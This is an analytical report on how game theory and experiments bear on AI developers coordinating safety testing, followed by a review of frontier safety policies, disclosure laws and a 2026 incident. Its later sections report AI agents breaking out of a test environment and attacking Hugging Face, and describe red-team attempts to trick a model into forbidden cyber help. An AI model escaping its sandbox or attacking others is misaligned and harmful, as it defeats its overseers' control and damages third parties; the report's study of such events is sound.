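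That is enough for joint testing to be an equilibrium. Suppose developer 1 tests whenever the danger is high, and developer 2 tests whenever the message arrives. When the danger is high, developer 1 is 90 per cent confident that its rival will test, so it expects 3.6 from testing and 2.9 from rushing. When the message arrives, developer 2 is certain that developer 1 is testing, so it gets 4 from testing and would get 3 from rushing. If the danger is high but the message is lost, developer 1 tests alone, but it accepts that risk because the probability is only 10 per cent.

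Adding confirmations makes things worse because a missing reply lowers the sender's confidence. Developer 1 is at first 90 per cent sure that its message arrived, but if it expects a reply and none comes, its confidence falls to 47 per cent. A longer chain of confirmations never produces common 0.9-belief either. Both developers can be 90 per cent sure that the danger is high only if the first message arrives, and both can be 90 per cent sure that they are both this sure only if the reply arrives too. Each further level of belief needs one more message, and some message always gets lost in the end. Morris and Shin show that common p-belief is likewise never reached for any p of one half or more, however reliable the messages are.

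Below one half things are very different. Suppose customers rewarded careful companies enough to raise a lone tester's payoff from 0 to 1.5. The belief cutoff would fall to 1/3. A developer that had received no reply would still be 47 per cent sure that its message had arrived, and it could test on that basis. Morris and Shin report a general result for such cases. If a fact has probability 1 − d at the outset, the players have a common prior and p is below one half, then the chance that the fact is common p-belief is at least

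1 − d(1 − p) ÷ (1 − 2p)

With d at 20 per cent and p at 1/3, this comes to 60 per cent, whatever system of messages the developers use. Reducing what a developer loses by testing alone can therefore partly replace better communication.

### Private assurances and public announcements

Suppose four developers each have a cutoff of 2/3, meaning that each will test only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all the others will. How they assure one another then matters a great deal. Private assurances would have to pass between six pairs of companies and would still leave each company unsure what the others had heard.

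Suppose developer 1 instead posts one public notice that the danger is high, and each rival independently has a 95 per cent chance of noticing it. Developer 1 is 86 per cent confident that all three will see it, and a rival that has seen it is 90 per cent confident that the other two have. When all of them have seen it, high danger is common 0.85-belief, and all four can test. Larger groups need more reliable readers. With ten rivals, developer 1 would be only 60 per cent confident that all had seen it, and the plan would fail.

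A mediator can also make coordination possible. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds one who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if the chance of a message failing is low enough. In the testing game, suppose a mediator sends each developer a separate message when the danger is high. A developer that receives one is 1 − e confident that its rival has one too, so both can test after receiving a message if e is at most 1/3.

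Neither a notice nor a mediator rules out joint rushing, which remains an equilibrium of the testing game even when the danger is common knowledge.

Assurances also need dates. Morris and Shin describe a case in which every message arrives, either at once or after a short delay. Suppose the delay is one day, the two possibilities are equally likely, and developer 1 tells developer 2 only that the danger is high. Each developer wants to start a long period of testing only when the other does. If developer 2 plans to start y days after receiving the message, then y days after sending it developer 1 thinks there is only an even chance that developer 2 has started, so it waits another day. If developer 1 plans to start x days after sending the message, developer 2 waits until x days after receiving it, because before then it is not confident enough that developer 1 has started. So x must equal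 y + 1 and y must equal x, which is impossible, and neither developer ever starts. The generals in Morris and Shin's story have no synchronised clocks, but companies have calendars, and an announcement that named a starting date would remove the problem.

Simple rules hold up better under imperfect information than finely graded ones. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two players choose from a continuous range and each wants to match the other. Suppose two developers must decide how many days to test, and each loses by testing for more or fewer days than its rival. High and low danger are equally likely. Developer 1 sees which it is, but developer 2 relies on a report that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. They would like to test for 60 days when the danger is high and 10 when it is low. If developer 2 follows that plan, developer 1 does best to test for 55 days when the danger is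 high and 15 when it is low. Developer 2's best reply to that is 51 and 19. Each reply shrinks the gap between the high-danger and low-danger figures by a fifth, so both developers converge on 35 days whatever the danger.

In this example, common p-belief is not enough for any p below 1, including 0.9. But the result depends on each developer choosing its number of days only to match its rival's. If a developer also gained directly from testing longer when the danger was high, some of the gap would remain. The example still gives a reason to prefer a fixed test period to a sliding scale that each company applies using its own estimate of the danger.

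### Private estimates of the danger

So far, developers have learned from messages that either arrive or do not, but in practice each company is more likely to have its own rough estimate of the stakes. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that small differences between such estimates can determine which equilibrium players reach. These are called global games. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through Carlsson and van Damme's original example, in which two players decide whether to make a risky investment.

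In the version below, t measures how worthwhile testing is, perhaps because of the danger it averts. Setting t to 4 gives the original testing game.

| | Developer 2 tests fully | Developer 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer 1 tests fully** | t, t | t − 4, 3 |
| **Developer 1 rushes** | 3, t − 4 | 2, 2 |

If both developers know t exactly, joint testing is an equilibrium when t is at least 3, and joint rushing is an equilibrium when t is at most 6. From 3 to 6, both are equilibria, and the belief cutoff, (6 − t)/3, falls from 1 to 0.

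Now suppose that each developer has only a private estimate of t, with a small random error, and that neither had any earlier reason to think one value more likely than another. A developer with an estimate below 3 rushes, because it expects testing to be worse than rushing even if its rival tests. A developer with an estimate just above 3 would test only if it were almost certain that its rival was testing. But there is almost an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 3 and the rival is rushing, so this developer rushes too. That raises the threshold below which both developers rush, and a developer with an estimate just above the new threshold faces the same problem. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold goes from 3 to about 3.2, then to about 3.4, and keeps rising.

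The same reasoning works downwards from 6. A developer with an estimate above 6 tests whatever its rival does, so one with an estimate just below 6 can be fairly confident that its rival will test, and tests as well. The two lines of reasoning meet at 4.5, where the belief cutoff is exactly one half. A developer with that estimate thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it is indifferent between testing and rushing. In the only equilibrium left, each developer tests if its estimate is above 4.5 and rushes if it is below.

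In the original testing game, t is 4, so with private estimates both developers will almost certainly rush, even if the errors are tiny and both can see that joint testing would be better for them. Game theorists call rushing the risk-dominant choice here, meaning it is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival equally likely to test or rush. Noise in the estimates has the same effect as the chain of emails. In an example by Kajii and Morris, two people each observe a number that is very close to the other's. If the numbers are always identical, a whole class of facts about them is common knowledge whenever true. If the numbers differ, but by a small enough amount, facts in that class are not even common p-belief for p above one half.

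Adding developers moves the dividing line if a single rushing company spoils the benefit for everyone who tests. In a group of n developers, a developer whose estimate is on the dividing line has a 1/n chance of having the lowest estimate, and only then will all the others test. The line is therefore at 6 − 3/n, which is 4.5 for two developers, 5 for three and 5.4 for five. Morris and Shin also consider a large group in which the payoff from the risky choice rises steadily with the share of others who make it, and in that case the line doesn't move.

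### What public information changes

A public report about t can make joint testing an equilibrium again when private estimates alone had ruled it out. Suppose an independent tester publishes an estimate with a standard error of 0.1, while each developer's private estimate has a standard error of 0.5. Both developers will base their views almost entirely on the report, and each knows that the other will. If the report puts t at 4, a developer no longer has to worry that its rival might think t is below 3.

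But if the report puts t at 5, it can do harm. With only private estimates, both developers would have tested, because 5 is above 4.5. With the report, each can rule out that its rival believes t is above 6 and will test regardless. Both equilibria are possible again, and if each developer expects the other to rush, they may end up in the worse one, where both rush. Other public information, such as news that a leading company had shortened its tests, might then determine which equilibrium they reach.

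A less precise report can leave only one equilibrium and still have a large effect. With the two standard errors swapped, so that the report's is 0.5 and the private estimates' is 0.1, the dividing line falls to about 4.2 if the report puts t at 5 and rises to about 4.8 if it puts t at 4. A developer whose best estimate of t, given all its evidence, is 4.6 in both cases tests in the first and rushes in the second, because it has learned something from the report about what its rival is likely to think. Morris and Shin use this kind of reasoning to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious. Traders care about how other traders will react, and they learn more about that from a public statement than from a private one.

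AI companies can watch many public signals, including release dates and one another's products, but no one designed these to encourage testing. Economists have studied a similar problem with market prices. Morris and Shin (2007) acknowledge in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* that prices are public signals the market itself produces, and that they can restore multiple equilibria where private information alone would leave only one.

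### Objections to these models

A reasonable objection to the electronic mail game is that nobody reasons through endless levels of what other people think. Suppose developer 1 thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that developer 2 will ignore this regress and test once it has received a message. When developer 1 gets a reply, it knows that its message arrived and is at least 70 per cent confident that developer 2 will test, so it tests too. If developer 2 knows this, it will test once it knows that its reply got through. A moderate belief that the other side is less sophisticated is therefore enough to stop coordination from unravelling.

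Morris and Shin reply that players in a global game do not need to reason through every level. A player who assumes that every split of opinion among the others is equally likely, and does what is best on that assumption, makes the same choice as one who has reasoned through all the levels. With two developers, this means assuming a 50 per cent chance that the rival will test. They admit that this is a shortcut for economists and does not describe how players actually think. It does not show that real companies would start from even odds. A developer that reasoned only two steps from the bottom, with errors of 0.1, would conclude that rivals with estimates below about 3.4 will rush. If its own estimate was 4, it could still decide to test. The next section covers laboratory experiments on how many steps people take.

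Others object that the results depend on how the theorist models the messages. Two developers can almost always coordinate with one unconfirmed message, but never with an endless chain of confirmed ones. Morris and Shin call the chain an artificial and foolish way to communicate, and no company has to use it. *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, partly answers this objection. It finds that coordination can still fail when messages have more realistic timing, and when more than two players hold public meetings that never include everyone. The result may also hold if players can choose whether to communicate. The partial meetings resemble the summits and forums where AI companies talk with different groups present. A meeting that leaves out one important rival may be a poor substitute for one that includes everyone.

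Morris and Shin also point out that people often cannot choose how they get their information. Two companies can agree to post a notice instead of exchanging emails, but they cannot agree to have the same private view of how dangerous a model is, so the global game fits their situation better than the electronic mail game. Its exact predictions are harder to rely on, because they depend on how precise private estimates are relative to public ones. Morris and Shin list this among the criticisms of the theory, since outsiders may not know what the signals are in real life, let alone how precise they are. Nobody has measured them for AI developers, so the 4.5 in the example does not predict when real companies would test.

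## What experiments show about common knowledge and races

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether people take more risks on each other when they have common knowledge. For *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), they ran four experiments with 1,033 participants, by Pacific Standard's count. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes the task, an online game between a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a certain profit or try to work with the other for a higher profit, which they got only if both chose to work together. This is an assurance game in which working together corresponds to full testing.

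The players learned the payoffs in one of three ways. With private knowledge, each found out separately. With shared knowledge, a messenger told them both, and each knew something about what the other had heard. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to everyone.

Thomas gave the press rough figures, which the blog New Savanna (2015) quotes. About 15 per cent of participants tried to work together with private knowledge, 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly lower figures for private and shared knowledge, about 10 per cent and just under half.

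The theory predicts this order, but not the middle figure. The reasoning of the electronic mail game implies that players without common knowledge should never take the risk, yet about half did after the messenger. The gap between 50 and 85 per cent could still decide the outcome of the testing game. A developer that expected its rival to behave like these participants would put the chance of the rival testing at 85 per cent after the loudspeaker and 50 per cent after the messenger. The belief cutoff is 67 per cent, so the developer would test in the first case and rush in the second.

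### How many steps people take

People may coordinate without common knowledge because they don't follow the regress very far. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel asked students to pick a number from 0 to 100, with a prize for whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. A student who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. One who expects the others to reason that way picks 22, and the process continues down to 0, the only equilibrium. The average in the first round was about 37, and most guesses fitted two or fewer steps of this reasoning.

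De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that earlier experiments did not show how a loudspeaker produces something that acts like common knowledge. A public event might trigger an urge to coordinate without any thought about what others know, much as corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon. The researchers therefore gave people stories in which two characters learned of an event, such as a car crash, and asked what each character knew about the other's knowledge.

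When both characters had watched the crash together, participants were 88 per cent confident, on average, that the characters knew about it. They were 76 per cent confident in beliefs nested two levels deep ("she knows that he knows") and still 73 per cent confident at six levels. Sixty-three per cent agreed that beliefs of any depth would be justified, compared with 23 per cent when one character had learned of the crash without the other's knowledge. People seem to treat an openly witnessed event as justifying the whole series of beliefs, without working through each level, which is close to David Lewis's account of reasons to believe.

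Participants also erred in the other direction, crediting characters with more nested knowledge than the stories justified when the event was not public. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) found a version of this error in a game where coordinating on the best outcome required common knowledge of a fact that could never become common knowledge. Players with only a few levels of shared knowledge acted as if they had common knowledge, and felt about as certain as if they did, despite heavy penalties for being wrong. Two executives who had exchanged private assurances could make the same mistake. This might help them if both made it, but if one realized they lacked common knowledge, the other would be left testing alone.

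### Public signals and larger groups

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), by Frank Heinemann, Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, compares public and private information about the payoffs themselves. Groups of 15 students chose repeatedly between a safe payment and a risky option that paid only if enough of the others chose it too. When an underlying value was higher, the risky option paid more and required fewer people to choose it. In some sessions everyone saw this value, while in others each student saw only a private estimate with a random error, as in the global game.

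Students mostly took the risk when the value was above some threshold and played safe below it. With private estimates, the thresholds were closer to the single threshold that the theory predicts. When everyone saw the value, students took the risk somewhat more often and came closer to the best joint outcome, though the difference was small. Thresholds were about as predictable in both conditions, contrary to the prediction that groups would vary more with public information because it allows several equilibria. The experiment gives little sign that a public report on a model's danger would tip companies from joint testing into joint rushing, although this could happen in theory.

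Group size has a much larger effect. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed this with the minimum-effort game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). They put 107 students into groups of 14 to 16, and each student chose an effort from 1 to 7. A student's pay rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with the student's own effort. Each student earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

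Any of the seven effort levels is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. About a third of the students began with 7, but within a few rounds the lowest choice in every group was 1. When students played repeatedly in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7. Equilibrium theory alone does not predict this difference, because the same equilibria exist at every group size. The difference does fit the argument that each extra developer makes it harder to be confident in all the others. The large groups failed to coordinate on 7 even though everyone knew the payoffs and knew that the others knew them.

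Communication can help larger groups coordinate, depending on how it reaches people. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (2009), Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher had successive groups play a minimum-effort game, with each group leaving advice for the next. Players did best when everyone received the advice and the experimenter also read it aloud, so that each player knew the others had heard it. Giving every player the same written advice without reading it aloud was less effective. This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to the difference between a document every AI company has received and one they have discussed in the same room.

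### An AI race in the laboratory

Unlike these experiments, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied a race. Of the 471 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, 340 finished. Participants were paired at random, and each acted for a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds.

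Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, a player also earned 1 point if both chose safe, 2 if both chose unsafe, 2.4 for choosing unsafe against a safe rival and 0.6 for choosing safe against an unsafe one. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, then risked losing everything. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

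The first case is players who pick one kind of development and stick to it. If both are always safe, each expects half the prize plus 1 point for each of nine rounds, or 59 points. With a maximum risk of r, a player who is always unsafe expects 121.6(1 − r) against a safe rival and 68(1 − r) against an unsafe one. A safe player facing an unsafe rival gets 5.4. Both-safe is therefore an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − r), which is true when r is about 0.515 or more. Both-unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − r) is at least 5.4, which is true when r is about 0.921 or less. Between these values both outcomes are equilibria, as in the assurance game.

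The table gives the expected points at each risk level, the resulting belief cutoff, and the share of unsafe choices participants made after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Belief cutoff | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | None: unsafe always pays more | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 56% |
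| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the cutoff is almost the same as in the testing game. At 90 per cent, a player needs hardly any confidence in the other, because unsafe development earns so little. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting their data that the higher risk would make people safer, but participants chose unsafe development equally often at both levels. The researchers later added a 10 per cent condition, in which participants chose unsafe development more often. But at that level both players earn slightly more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so they face no dilemma.

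Real participants could switch between safe and unsafe play from round to round, which complicates the comparison. A player who plays unsafe once and then safe beats an always-safe rival by half a step, at very little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing safe was no longer part of any equilibrium. When the risk of a setback is 10 or 60 per cent, players in equilibrium start unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race and can never suffer the setback, because the loser is not exposed to it.

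After each round, participants saw their rival's last choice, points, accumulated risk and progress, so they learned of an unsafe choice as soon as the round ended. More than half of all choices were still unsafe. However, participants could not talk or make promises, and no group played without this information, so the experiment does not show how much visibility helped or hurt.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of a participant's next one. If both had been level and the participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. In a second regression, which allowed each pair its own baseline, the estimate was about half as large and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Players would be expected to copy each other in an assurance game, but people also do so in repeated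 prisoner's dilemmas, so the copying doesn't show which game the participants thought they were in.

The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 per cent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the regression left out the participant's first choice (p = 0.113). The effect reversed for participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, who were slightly more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

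Lagging participants may have played unsafe for a reason other than catching up. Under the rules, only winners can suffer the setback, so someone who expects to lose risks nothing by playing unsafe. A lagging AI developer that cut its safety tests, however, could suffer a setback even if it lost the race.

### Language models in the same race

A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), had each of seven language models race against a copy of itself in the same game and compared the first five rounds with those of the human participants.

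| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The averages don't show that people's play was more varied than Claude Opus 5's. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, which covered 87 per cent of the players' records. All eleven occurred among the people, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into just two. That model played unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. Its average of 33 per cent implies that it was almost always safe at 60 per cent as well. This strategy is the equilibrium between unconditional players with the highest payoff at each level of risk,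 and the human participants' play was far from it. But a model that plays a copy of itself has a much easier coordination problem than two strangers do.

The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap in the race best predicted those of GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, but GPT-5.4-nano did so about 85 per cent of the time regardless of position. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model. The payoffs and instructions changed along with the number of players, so this is weak evidence against the theory that larger groups find restraint harder.

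It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly only for the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent. Describing a company's executive as more or less fond of risk changed some models' rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In the earlier experiment, people's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, had almost no relation to how they played.

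Language models do not reliably distinguish a stag hunt, or assurance game, from a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 mostly older models on written scenarios about AI risks, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 317 stag hunts. The models reached the best joint outcome in 47 per cent of the dilemmas and 57 per cent of the stag hunts. Theory predicts a gap in that direction, since cooperation can be an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. The gap was large for Gemini 3 Flash, which reached the best joint outcome in 18 per cent of the dilemmas and 85 per cent of the stag hunts. But five models did better in the dilemmas, including Claude 4.5 Opus, with 98 per cent there and 70 per cent in the stag hunts. Such a model seems to cooperate because it generally favours good joint outcomes, and to become more cautious when cooperation depends on trusting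 the other side.

### From participants to companies

The experiments are better evidence of the effect of changing what people know than of how often companies would cooperate. Thomas and his co-authors kept the payoffs fixed and changed only how the players learned them, and the share who took the risk of cooperating rose from around 15 to 85 per cent. There is no obvious reason why executives would be immune to an effect this large. But the 85 per cent figure comes from a game with small rewards and no investors, so it would be a mistake to use it in a forecast about Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

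Companies also have time and staff to think about their rivals, but this may not help them coordinate. The participants who coordinated with shared knowledge may have done so because they did not reason very far. A company whose analysts consider what a competitor believes about the company's beliefs might find more reasons to rush. But companies can also talk to each other and build reputations that outlast a single race, which participants in the AI race experiment could not do.

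A more basic problem is that experimenters choose the payoffs. The butcher and the baker knew that working together was best if both did it, while AI developers may disagree about whether joint restraint is best for them. In the race experiment, a company's accident could also hurt only that company, so the results apply more to a company's fear of ruining itself than to a disaster that would harm everyone.

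The results from language models are even weaker evidence, because a short description of an executive could drastically change how some models played. These results would matter more if companies began letting models make such decisions.

The most useful experiment for developers deciding what to disclose would vary how much players see of their rivals, how late they see it, and whether they can make binding promises. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, monitoring and commitment among the extensions they would like tested.

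## Published thresholds, test reports and disclosure laws

AI developers mostly have to rely on what their rivals publish, whereas participants in the race experiment saw their rival's last move after every round. A frontier safety policy sets out a company's capability thresholds, how it tests for them and what safeguards it requires once a model reaches one. A system card is a report that a company issues with a new model, giving test results and describing the model's safeguards. In principle, rivals can learn a company's standards and thresholds from its policy, and something about its conduct from its system cards.

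OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes both. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report on the post, OpenAI cited its recent pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, when it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI had a reason to stress this, because it was arguing for common standards. But its main rivals also publish safety policies, and one might expect OpenAI to have learned from them whether the standards were comparable.

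### How companies word a threshold

The policies are hard to compare even on a single danger such as biological weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, calls its first major threshold Tier 2. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

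In 2025, Anthropic's nearest equivalent to Tier 2 covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Google DeepMind's covered models that could help people with low to moderate resources enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. A model that helped a novice grow a known pathogen but not spread it could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. A model that helped only trained biologists with little money might cross only Google DeepMind's. To convert one threshold into another, a rival would have to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon and how often they would succeed.

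That year, Meta asked whether its model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so it did not count help that people could already get elsewhere. xAI instead required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. An outsider with the questions could check xAI's threshold more easily than Meta's judgement, but it measures how often the model refuses rather than how much it knows.

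The tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are even harder to compare. OpenAI starts with automated tests that serve as proxies for the real danger. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but leaves those scores out of its framework. It then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". A rival that copied the framework word for word could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model.

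OpenAI's commitments after a model crosses a threshold can depend on which of its policies applies. Its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels, High and Critical, in its second version, from April 2025. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines Critical and Tier 3 in almost the same words. But the newer framework mainly covers externally deployed models, and it covers internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading human oversight. A rival that read only the newer document would underestimate what OpenAI has promised to do before release.

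### What rivals learned from Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model is at that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included the test material, so it built a version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript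 in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system.

These results gave rivals a fairly detailed picture of what Astra could do. They revealed less about OpenAI's standards, because OpenAI based its decision on the whole investigation and did not say which result would have been enough alone. Another company might not count a browser and an operating system as "many" critical systems. If a rival with a similar policy announced no Critical model, OpenAI could not tell whether the rival had weaker models, tested them less thoroughly or read "many" more strictly.

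The same problem applies to safeguards. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards as a whole sufficient for release. Rivals therefore know that 91.5 per cent was acceptable in combination with the other safeguards, but not whether 80 per cent would have been. They also know that OpenAI restarted a large training run after introducing new security requirements, but OpenAI described those requirements only in general terms.

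The delay may have been more informative than the test results. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI is careful, meaning it will test fully. If a careful company would call its safeguards sufficient 95 per cent of the time and a careless one 90 per cent, hearing that claim raises the rival's confidence only to 61 per cent. That is below the belief cutoff of 2/3 in the testing game, so the rival rushes. But if a careful company would delay training 80 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent, seeing a delay raises the rival's confidence from 60 to 86 per cent, and the rival tests.

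However, a careless company in OpenAI's position might also have delayed. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards. If 70 per cent of careless companies would have delayed under such pressure, the rival's confidence rises only to 63 per cent, and the rival rushes after all.

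A company may still give customers access to a model it has rated Critical. In November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find security flaws and write attacks that use them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. A competitor that had planned its own releases expecting the rating to keep such a model off the market would have been wrong.

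### What the law makes public

Until 2025, companies published these documents voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework (Fortune, 2026) and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, companies can meet many of their duties under the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Under each of these laws, some information goes to the public and some only to officials.

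| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, material changes to it within 30 days, and a report with each new model | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
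| EU AI Act and its code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk | Full framework and model reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Illinois has gone further than disclosure by requiring outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Officials can receive much more information than the public does. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the European code. CIO Dive notes that the European rules also call for technical documentation for EU officials to review. Rivals cannot see that documentation. The code also doesn't bind every company equally. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, although the AI Act itself applies to both.

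A report sent only to a regulator may lead the regulator to act, but rivals do not learn what the company has done. California keeps incident reports out of its public records and will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. These summaries can make companies suspect blameless rivals. Suppose a summary shows that one of three companies has lost control of a model. Each of the other two knows it was not responsible, so without other information it sees a 50% chance that either rival was. If the state had named the company, the other two could have kept trusting each other.

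Some serious events fall outside the reporting rules. SB 53 generally requires a report when unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it leads to injuries or damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face did not count. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

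### Internal models, failed tests and exceptions

Developers publish system cards when they release models, so rivals mostly see reports on models that their developers judged safe enough to sell. A company that abandons a model after a failed safety test may never publish a card for it. The public can see ten reassuring reports from a company without knowing whether it stopped five other models or none. A rival would draw very different conclusions in each case about how the company applies its thresholds.

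Models can also do harm before release. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing two models, one of which it had not released. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. A rival that relied on system cards would have learned of the unreleased model's dangerous behaviour only because of the attack.

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he also alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" from his investigators.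 He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He added that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. But if a state with subpoena powers has trouble finding out what happened inside a company, competitors are unlikely to learn more from the company's website.

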